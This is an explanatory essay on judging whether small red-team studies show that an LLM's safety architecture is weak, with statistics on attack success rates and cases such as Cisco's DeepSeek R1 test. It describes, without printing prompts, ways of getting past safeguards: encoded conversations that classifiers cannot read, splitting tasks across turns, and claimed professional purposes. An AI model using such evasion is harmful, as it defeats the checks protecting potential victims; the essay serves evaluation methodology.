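# When a small red-team study supports the claim that a model's safety architecture is weak

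## What a red-team study tests and what a safety architecture is

A red-team study is a test in which people or programs try to make a system do what it should refuse. To test a chatbot or another product built on a large language model, the testers write prompts that ask for something the provider prohibits, such as working malware, and note whether they get it. A prompting method that gets past the provider's protections is called a jailbreak, or bypass. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers, consultancies and government institutes run them afterwards.

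Many red-team studies are small. Testers try a few dozen prompts, find that some work, and conclude that the design of the model's protections is weak. That inference can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government put Claude Fable 5 under export controls after learning of one reported bypass, and that the company suspended the model for every user. Whether the inference is sound depends partly on what the testers were attacking, because a deployed AI system includes more than a model.

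### One request, layer by layer

A safeguard is any single measure against misuse. The safety architecture is the whole arrangement of safeguards around a deployed model, including how they depend on one another. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar arrangements. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring among Fable 5's protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection in its September 2026 account of the model GPT-6 Astra.

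Access control determines who can send a request. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model and has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. This keeps strangers from using the most dangerous configuration, but it does little to stop an approved customer who turns to crime or a thief who has a customer's password. It also stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the other components, according to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

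Next, an input classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four bands of use: prohibited (which includes ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, a buffer that Anthropic calls the safety margin. As a result, they block ordinary programmers whose work happens to look suspicious. The main difficulty for this layer is detecting disguised requests. The UK AI Security Institute describes a case in which an attacker and a capable model converse in a language or encoding that the weaker classifier cannot follow. Classifiers are also limited by what they are built to catch, so one built for biological misuse may not block requests for malware.

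If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse it. Developers train this behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. According to The Indian Express, the developer usually shows the model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the model learns to recognise others like them. This training is only partly effective. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI depends on its other layers for the requests that Astra does not refuse, about one in twelve on these tests.

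An output classifier then reads what the model has written and can catch a dangerous reply to a request that looked innocent. It has more trouble when the attacker splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several turns or conversations. OpenAI says it has worked on how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, presumably for this reason.

Monitoring comes last, after the user has the reply. The provider searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and bans the accounts behind them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic used such monitoring to find Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The same article cites experts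 who object that the volume of traffic is enormous and that providers hesitate to bar legitimate customers. Monitoring cannot take back a reply, but it can cut short a harmful project that needs many of them.

Anthropic calls the combination defence in depth. No layer is perfect, but an attacker has to get through all of them. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," a company spokesperson told the newspaper. That is true only to the extent that the layers fail independently, and a single disguise might well get a request past both a classifier and the model behind it. A tester who obtains complete, working ransomware on an ordinary account knows that every layer acting during the conversation failed to stop it. A one-day study will rarely show whether the provider would have closed the account the next morning.

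### What a study records

The basic data in a red-team study are prompt-level results, showing whether a given prompt drew a prohibited reply from a given system. A judge, which may be a person, a written rubric or another model, decides whether the reply is prohibited. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that drew a prohibited reply.

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests the fraction of attacks that worked, but published figures generally give the fraction of goals (harmful requests) that the attacker achieved, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. These fractions can differ when the attacker may try more than once per request. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance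 of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. An ASR therefore means little without its attempt budget, the number of tries allowed per request.

The same attacks can accurately be reported as having a low or a high success rate, depending on whether one counts attempts or target behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in spring 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute. Over a month, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for acting on a user's behalf, to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts worked, or between 3% and 4%. But each of the 22 models failed at least once on every target behaviour the organisers set, which is a rate of 100%.

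A number like that needs a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about who attacks, with what access, skill and budget, and for what goal. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this idea. In their account, a study should fix the criteria for counting a reply as a success, the population of harmful goals from which its test prompts come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The ASR then estimates the probability of success over that population under those conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* adds a control that many studies leave out. The test set should include harmless prompts that deserve an answer, because a model that refuses every sensitive question will look perfect if testers count only refusals.

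Attacks can also be manual or automated. In manual testing, people write the prompts, and their inventiveness can uncover failures that nobody had listed. In automated testing, a program replays a stored set of prompts or another model writes new ones, which produces more prompts but usually less inventive ones. Either kind of attack is adaptive if the attacker reads each reply and changes the next attempt accordingly. Adaptive testing is more rigorous, because a real adversary who gets a refusal will try something else.

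Automating the attacks introduces other failures. *ADVERSA* (2026) used a model as the attacker in five conversations with each of three other models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two of its five and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. But the attacking model refused to write some of the attacks on Gemini, losing three turns out of a possible ten, so Gemini's better score partly reflects a lighter attack.

### Why small studies are common, and two ways to misread them

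Red-team studies can be small because they have to be done quickly. Businesses want to know about a new model in the week it comes out, and the London firm Holistic AI, in its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*, dates its audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 28 February 2025, days after the model's release. Small studies also cost less. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew harmful replies from six models for less than $50, The Indian Express reports, whereas the agent competition offered $171,800 in prizes alone. Outsiders also lack access. Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, reports that Holistic AI could not run its full set of prompts on Grok-3 because the model did not yet have an API.

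A small study can show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", since one verified example is enough, whatever the sample size. The developer may never have thought to look for that failure, and the example gives them something concrete to fix.

A few successful attacks are not enough to show that a system's safety architecture is weak. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. (Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, which had then been public for only a few days.) If every system in a group has been broken, a successful attack doesn't distinguish the weak ones from the strong ones, but the effort it required can. The institute's expert broke one model in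 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique.

The effort needed to jailbreak a single system also depends on the request. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He said this partly explains why models look easy to break on social media and hard to break in company documents.

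The opposite mistake is to call a system strong because a few attacks failed. Holistic AI's audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clear example. The firm, which sells a platform for auditing AI models, gave the model 37 jailbreak prompts of known types. An automated grader classified the replies, and human experts checked the classifications. All 37 replies were safe, as were the replies to the audit's 200 other prompts. The firm wrote of "flawless adversarial resistance" and told businesses that they could deploy the model "with confidence", but it also put a question mark after "The Most Secure Model Yet" in its title and recommended continued monitoring.

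The figure of 237 safe replies out of 237 is limited evidence of safety. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) reported that the firm's audit of GPT-4.5 two weeks later used 37 jailbreak prompts, 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. That total is also 237, and if the mix was the same, 100 of the prompts given to Claude were harmless. A model can score well on such a mix while failing most of the jailbreaks. In the audit's comparison table, DeepSeek R1 blocked only 12 of the 37 but was still rated 89% safe overall.

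The 37 attacks separated models that withstood familiar jailbreaks from models that did not, since Grok-3 blocked just one. They could not rank Claude against OpenAI's o1, because both blocked all 37. A developer can also train against well-known jailbreaks before release, so blocking them is weak evidence about how a model will handle new ones. Even a random sample of 37 attacks would have left a confidence interval several percentage points wide, and this sample was not random. The audit also did not cover the whole architecture. Anthropic ran continuous classifiers over prompts and outputs to look for harmful use, and 37 safe replies are almost no evidence of how well those classifiers worked.

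Harder tests followed within weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most robust models in the agent competition of March and April 2025, but participants still broke it on every target behaviour. In April, *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) reported a 96.2% success rate against it with adaptive multi-turn attacks. Both tests assumed different attackers from Holistic AI's, and the competition's targets were agents that could use tools, so neither test shows that the firm miscounted, but its count was too narrow a basis for the advice it gave.

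### Three meanings of "weak"

Someone who calls a safety architecture weak may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim may be that an attacker needs little time, skill or money to bypass the system. The UK institute's hours of expert effort are a rough measure of this. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in summer 2026, has four axes, and two of them are close to this. They rate how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

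The claim may instead be that the system is harmful when bypassed. This depends on the scale's other two axes, which are what the attacker gains beyond the tools and models already available, and how many different tasks the technique unlocks. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before anyone else, that would have been serious, but the same behaviour today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the vulnerability. The UK AI Security Institute similarly cautions about its own results that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or of no use to a novice.

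An attack's ease and its harm vary separately. Getting a chatbot to reveal its standing instructions may be easy and harmless (Anthropic publishes Claude's), while a technique that takes an expert seven hours may enable biological misuse. Anthropic drafted its scale just after a dispute over its own model, which is a reason to examine its scoring, but the distinction between ease and harm does not depend on that scoring.

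The remaining claim is that the architecture is badly designed. This means that some property of the training or the arrangement of safeguards causes the failure, and changing that property would remove it. One example would be a classifier too limited to interpret text that the model behind it can interpret. Easy bypasses may be a symptom of bad design, but they can also result from a choice that the provider would defend. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that a few plain sentences claiming a legitimate professional purpose would get Claude to attack a computer network. The Indian Express reports that LayerX told Anthropic and that the gap was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. LayerX's chief executive thinks that leaving such gaps open will backfire as attacks multiply, and he may be right. He and Anthropic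 disagree about how to weigh the harm to victims against the use to defenders, and finding more successful prompts would not settle that disagreement.

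## What a successful jailbreak can and cannot show

Testers who jailbreak a model usually want to draw broader conclusions from their success, such as that the model fails most of the time or that its developer trained it badly. These conclusions need different evidence, so a study can support one well without supporting another.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would refute it |
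|---|---|---|
| It happened once | The exact prompt, the full reply, the model version and settings, and a stated rule that the reply breaks | The reply is harmless or useless, or it came from a different system |
| It can be repeated | Fresh runs of the same prompt, with the failures counted, preferably by someone else | Other testers run the prompt on the same version and rarely or never succeed |
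| It happens at a given rate | A defined set of requests, a random sample from it, a stated attempt budget and a reliable judge | A larger sample or a better judge gives a rate outside the stated margin |
| It works broadly | One technique, held fixed, tried on many kinds of request | The technique works on only a few kinds, or each success needed its own prompt |
| This system is worse than that one | The same requests, attacker effort and judge for both systems, and a record of which safeguards were on | The gap closes when the conditions match |
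| A named design feature is the cause | Two versions of a system that differ only in that feature, of which only one fails | Removing the feature leaves the failure in place |

The claims are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. A comparison between two systems can be sound even if the jailbreak works on only one kind of request, and a good experiment to test a cause may need only a few prompts. But proving a modest claim does not justify asserting a bolder one.

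Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary medical trial to distinguish description, inference and evaluation. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Reporting those rates describes the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would benefit too is an inference, and calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which may also depend on its side effects and cost. In red teaming, "the jailbreak worked on 30 of these 50 requests" is a description, and "the model is unsafe" is an evaluation.

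Even a single success needs checking, because a model can comply with a request and still provide little of use. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI checked the replies for keywords that a useful answer to each question would contain. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the replies. A judge who recorded only whether the model refused would have missed this.

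Repetition matters because a model's replies vary from run to run. Raising a setting called temperature increases this variation by making the model pick less likely words more often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, and drew 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, whereas an earlier study that drew one reply to each prompt had counted 31% as successes. So if a tester tries a technique 50 times and reports the one success, that success may be due to retrying rather than to the technique.

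Failing to repeat a jailbreak is also inconclusive if the provider has changed the system since the original report, because the change may have fixed a real flaw.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 rivalled leading American models on mathematics and coding, and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek also published the model's weights. At the end of the month, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a safety test of R1.

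The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. For each request, an automated program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, was 100% for R1.

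Cisco's study shows beyond reasonable doubt that attackers could jailbreak R1. For that to be false, the judge would have to have been wrong about all 50 successes, despite some human checking. It is less certain how many of the successes were dangerous, because Cisco counted "affirmative" answers and did not report whether they were accurate. HarmBench also includes requests that have little to do with safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model, reports that R1 did badly on the benchmark's intellectual property requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If Cisco's sample included requests like that, some of the 50 successes were copyright problems.

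There was less evidence that others could repeat the result. Cisco chose temperature 0 partly for reproducibility, but its post did not include the attack prompts or a detailed procedure. DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 in its own benchmark tests because 0 led to repetitive output and unstable scores. A jailbreak that works reliably at 0 may be either more or less reliable at the settings people use.

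Cisco measured the success rate better than many small studies do, because it sampled at random from a defined set. Fifty successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%, which is still very high. But Cisco's post does not give the number of attempts allowed per request. Although Cisco wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", its program was searching for a version of each request that worked, so R1 may have blocked many prompts along the way. Fortune (2025) misleadingly described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, which would mean that all 50 worked on the first try, a much more alarming result than the one Cisco reported.

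The successful attacks covered six categories of harm, so R1 failed on a broad range of subjects. They are not evidence of a universal jailbreak, because the program could find a different attack for each request. Cisco did not claim to have found one. It called R1 "highly susceptible to algorithmic jailbreaking", which fairly describes what it tested.

Cisco's comparison with other models is partly sound. It wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown at least partial resistance. SecurityWeek reports attack success rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the remaining models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36%, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 96%.

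Out of 50 requests, 26% is 13 successes and 96% is 48. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 13 and R1's 50. Llama's 48 is only two requests lower than R1's total, and if two equally vulnerable models differed on two requests, both differences would favour the same model half the time. The test therefore shows that R1 did much worse than o1 and Claude, but not that it is more vulnerable than Llama.

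Even the gap between R1 and o1 may reflect safeguards outside the models. Cisco credited o1's "model guardrails", but outsiders can use o1 only through OpenAI's service, where other safeguards may also act. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a comparison from the same weeks, found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe replies as OpenAI's o3-mini, but the researchers believed that a separate check for policy violations had stopped many of the requests to o3-mini. They were testing a beta version and did not know whether the check would remain in the public release.

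Cisco's statement about the cause has the least evidence to support it. It suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, namely reinforcement learning, step-by-step self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The wording is cautious, but Cisco did not test this idea, because it did not vary the training of any model. Its results also fit the conjecture badly. The most resistant model in the comparison, o1, is also a reasoning model, while Llama 3.1 405B is not one but did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is an even less likely cause. As Cisco explains it, distillation makes smaller models from a large one, so it cannot have weakened the large R1 that the small ones came from.

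A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had done little to make R1 safe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. A reader made a similar point under Cisco's post and objected to the word "compromised". Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells a product for testing and protecting AI models and used the post to recommend third-party guardrails. This is no reason to doubt the 50 successes, which others could check, but Cisco should have given more evidence for a conjecture that supported its sales pitch.

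### What later tests of DeepSeek models found

DeepSeek itself later published the most useful data on the cause, in a safety report within *DeepSeek-R1*. According to the report, the company wrote 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. It tested its models both alone and behind the filter it uses on its own service. The filter checks each query against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to another model for review, and withdraws replies that fail.

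| System | Unsafe replies to plain questions | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

V3 is DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek built it and R1 from the same base model, so comparing the two controls for much more than comparing R1 with o1 does. Jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate by 61 percentage points and V3's by 19. Something in R1's later training therefore seems to have made it easier to jailbreak, which lends some support to Cisco's guess. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

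But the two models' later training may have differed in several ways, including how much of it dealt with safety, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Training a model to reason also does not always have this effect. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a test of reasoning models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus failed on only 2.1% of 96 jailbreak prompts. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train versions of one model, changing only one part of the training.

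The filter matters more when judging the architecture than when judging the model. With the filter on, jailbreaks drew fewer unsafe replies from R1 than plain questions did, presumably because the jailbreak templates triggered the filter. Cisco's remark that R1 "lacks robust guardrails" is therefore a good description of the bare weights, which anyone can run without a filter, but a doubtful description of DeepSeek's service. However, DeepSeek was evaluating its own system, and its random combinations of templates and questions did not adapt to the filter as an attacker would. The filtered system also rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright, so its low rate of unsafe replies is little evidence of how it would handle a request that the keyword list missed.

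The comparison with American models held up better than the explanation. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an updated R1, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the American models. CAISI used different requests from Cisco's and found a gap as wide as the one Cisco found between R1 and o1. The US government was not a neutral party, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But tests by people who had no such stake found a difference in the same direction.

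It is harder to tell how much of that gap came from the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the vendors' services, which would have removed DeepSeek's filter. CAISI could not have done this with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because their developers keep the weights private. Its American group included one open-weight model, gpt-oss, and comparing R1-0528 with that model alone would be closer to like with like.

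CAISI was more explicit in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It notes that it ran the Chinese models without added safeguards, as someone hosting them privately would, and the American models with the safeguards that the public gets. It warns that the Chinese vendors' own services might give different results. The comparison is reasonable for deciding which product to fear or use, but finding out which developer trains its models more safely would require a different test.

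Rates depended heavily on the test. R1-0528 answered 94% of CAISI's requests, but it failed on 39.6% of the 96 jailbreak prompts in *FlagEval Findings Report*. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 failed on none of them. The ranking stayed the same across the two tests while the rate fell by more than half, so a figure like 94% or 100% means little without the requests and attacks that produced it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported bypass rates of 98% to 100% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026.

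GLM-5.2 is a counterexample to broader theories about Chinese or open-weight models. CAISI found it moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and it refused most malicious cyber requests. Yet it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits but had no openly malicious framing. A tester who looked only for jailbreaks would have rated its cyber safeguards fairly highly, even though an attacker who worded requests neutrally would not have needed a jailbreak.

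### "An attacker needs only one"

Security engineers have a serious objection to this grading. An attacker needs only one working exploit to get in, not a representative sample or a fair comparison, so a defender doesn't answer the objection by replying that the other 49 attempts failed. On this view, a single verified jailbreak shows that the architecture is weak.

The objection holds for absolute claims. One verified counterexample disproves a claim that nobody can bypass a model's safeguards, or that the model will never give a particular reply. If one complete answer to a question would be enough to cause a disaster, a single success on that question is the failure that matters, however the model handles other requests.

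A successful jailbreak shows that a model's safety architecture can be bypassed, but not that it is weak. Every model in Cisco's comparison complied with some of the requests, including o1 with 13 of the 50. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reports that models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit by fine-tuning the models on data of their choosing. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that jailbreaks written by R1 raised the ASR by 62.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 72.5 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, both of which had been trained for safety. The UK AI Security Institute also succeeded against every system it tested. If one bypass were enough to make an architecture weak, all of these would be weak, and the label would not help anyone choose between them or decide which to fix first.

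Bayes' rule makes this precise. The odds that a system is weak, once a tester has found a bypass, are

odds(weak | bypass) = odds(weak) × P(bypass | weak) / P(bypass | strong).

In this example, o1 is the strong system and R1 the weak one. If a red team tries ten requests, and each succeeds independently at the rate Cisco measured, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95%, against o1 and close to 100% against R1. The ratio is about 1.05, so a tester who began with even odds that the system was the weak one should think it only 51% likely after finding at least one bypass.

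The number of bypasses is strong evidence of which model was tested. If all ten requests succeed, the same calculation overwhelmingly favours R1, because o1 would produce that result about once in 700,000 trials.

Average success rates understate the risk because an attacker chooses the request and the technique and can keep trying. This is a good reason to measure how long a capable attacker needs to get the most dangerous replies. A single success doesn't show this unless the testers recorded how much effort it took. The jailbreak may also be one of many similar ones, which the testers can check by trying variations.

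A jailbreak may justify suspending a model even if it proves nothing, because waiting for proof may be reckless when the possible harm is extreme. If an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a reported bypass would lead to a disaster, and that the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as suspending the model, the expected harm from waiting is five times the harm from suspension. Suspending the model is therefore reasonable, even though the official thinks a disaster is unlikely.

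This argument justifies the suspension, but it doesn't add support for the claim that the model's safeguards were weak. People who later cite the suspension as proof of that claim are treating the official's worry as a second test. The export controls that followed the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 are evidence of what the US government feared, but not of how the model's safeguards performed.

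Precaution also has to apply evenly. If an official suspends a model because it has dangerous capabilities and somebody has bypassed its safeguards, the same reason applies to every other model with similar capabilities, since a determined tester can probably bypass their safeguards too. Suspending only one of them requires evidence that it is worse than the rest.

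## How much a small number of prompts can establish

A success rate measured on 50 prompts is an estimate, because a different draw of 50 would have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Small samples give wide intervals, but a few dozen prompts can still answer some questions if the testers chose them fairly and the trials were independent.

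### Intervals and the rule of three

The calculation is easiest when every attack succeeds, as in Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1. If an attack works on a share *p* of the requests in some population, it works on all 50 of a random sample with probability *p*^50. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method puts the lower limit at the value of *p* for which 50 successes out of 50 would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*^50 = 0.025 gives 0.929, so the true rate is very likely at least 93%.

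The same reasoning applies when every attack fails. Holistic AI's audit found 0 successes in 37 attacks, so the upper limit is 9.5%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^37 = 0.025. A model that failed on 2% of such attacks would block all 37 nearly half the time.

Results in the middle are less informative. If 12 of 20 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval, another standard method, runs from about 39% to 78%, so the tester cannot say that the attack works more than half the time.

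When none of *n* prompts succeeds, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/*n* on the success rate *p*. The limit comes from putting the whole 5% on one side and solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For 37 prompts the limit is about 8%, slightly below the 9.5% above because the two-sided interval puts half of its 5% on the other side.

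The rule helps in interpreting the perfect scores that developers now publish. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2%. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that these attacks had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get a perfect score more than one time in five on either test. Even 0 failures in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests.

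A small study is better at showing that a system fails often than at showing that it rarely fails. If all 50 attacks succeed, the result rules out success rates below 93%, and a rate that high is alarming. If none succeed, it rules out rates above 7%, but a rate of up to 7% is not reassuring if attackers can choose their request and try again. Six successes in six random trials are enough to put the lower limit on the success rate above one half.

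Many evaluations use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) from the observed rate *p*. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data. They picked 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well even with few questions, as did Bayesian intervals that assumed at the start that all rates were equally likely.

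Bowyer and colleagues call this a "fairly catastrophic failure". That seems strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, but the true rates they used were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula is much worse near the ends of that range, where red teams often work. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, a test of 50 prompts will find no failures 36% of the time. The formula then gives an interval of 0% plus or minus 0, which excludes the true rate. Wilson intervals avoid this problem and take no more effort.

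A confidence interval applies only to the population that the prompts came from. Cisco's 93% applies only to HarmBench requests attacked by Cisco's program. The prompts may also not fit the category they are labelled with. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. That comparison had reported a success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI banned. Of the ten prompts in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A larger sample of similar prompts would have narrowed the interval, but the rate would still have had little to do with OpenAI's policy.

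### Fixing the prompts in advance

Intervals also require that the prompts be chosen without regard to the results. Red-teamers routinely violate this requirement, because they find jailbreaks by trying many wordings and keeping the ones that work.

Suppose a model complies with 20% of certain requests, however the tester words them. The tester tries 40 wordings on ten requests each. There is a 74% chance that at least one wording will succeed on five or more of its ten requests by luck alone. If one succeeds on five and the tester reports only that wording, readers will see a 50% success rate with a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. That interval excludes the true rate, and readers could not tell this from the reported numbers. On ten new requests, the same wording would succeed twice on average.

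The remedy is to separate searching from measuring. A tester with 60 requests could use 20 to develop the jailbreak and then run the finished version once on the other 40, which should be drawn at random and kept out of sight during development. The tester should also fix the number of trials in advance, since stopping as soon as the rate looks impressive is another way of selecting results. Someone who has already searched without a held-out set can still publish the successful prompts as examples, but 20 prompts chosen because they worked can't give a success rate, because they leave out the failed attempts.

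Selecting strong attacks is legitimate in a stress test. According to Anthropic, the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 4.5 system card uses attacks from a public arena that had worked against several models. Such a benchmark can show which models withstand strong known attacks. These attacks should succeed much more often than ordinary attempts (only 3% to 4% of the attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 competition worked), so a reader who took the benchmark's success rates as typical would overestimate the danger from a casual attacker. The benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is, as Anthropic warns in the card, because it contains only known attacks.

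### Many trials from few templates

Testers often build a large test by inserting different requests into a few jailbreak texts, called templates. Twenty templates with ten requests each make 200 trials, but those trials are not independent, because a template that works on one request will probably work on others.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per template and *r* is the correlation between trials that share a template. The correlation is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if each template either always works or always fails. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 trials carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent ones. For an observed rate of 60%, the interval is 53% to 67% if the trials are treated as independent, and about 44% to 74% after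 the correction.

Running more requests through the same templates does little to improve precision. With 20 templates at *r* = 0.5, no number of trials can give more precision than 20/0.5 = 40 independent trials. Adding 20 new templates would double that limit. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same distinction between sources and problems to planning the precision of model evaluations.

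Published tests often run each prompt several times. For the system card, Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each in its programming tool, Claude Code. Without extra mitigations, Opus 4.5 refused 77.8% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4%. If all 490 runs per model were independent, that gap would be about three standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance would be unlikely to explain it. If *r*, the correlation between runs of the same prompt, is 0.5, each set of 490 runs gives about as much information as 89 independent runs, and the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Both models faced the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would recover some precision, but the card's table gives only the totals.

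Clustering can matter even more when successes are rare. In a post on prompt injection defenses, Anthropic reports a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards in a web browser. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and each figure in the chart comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which suggests only a few dozen environments. If a few weak environments produced most of the successes, a slightly different selection of web pages could have given a very different rate.

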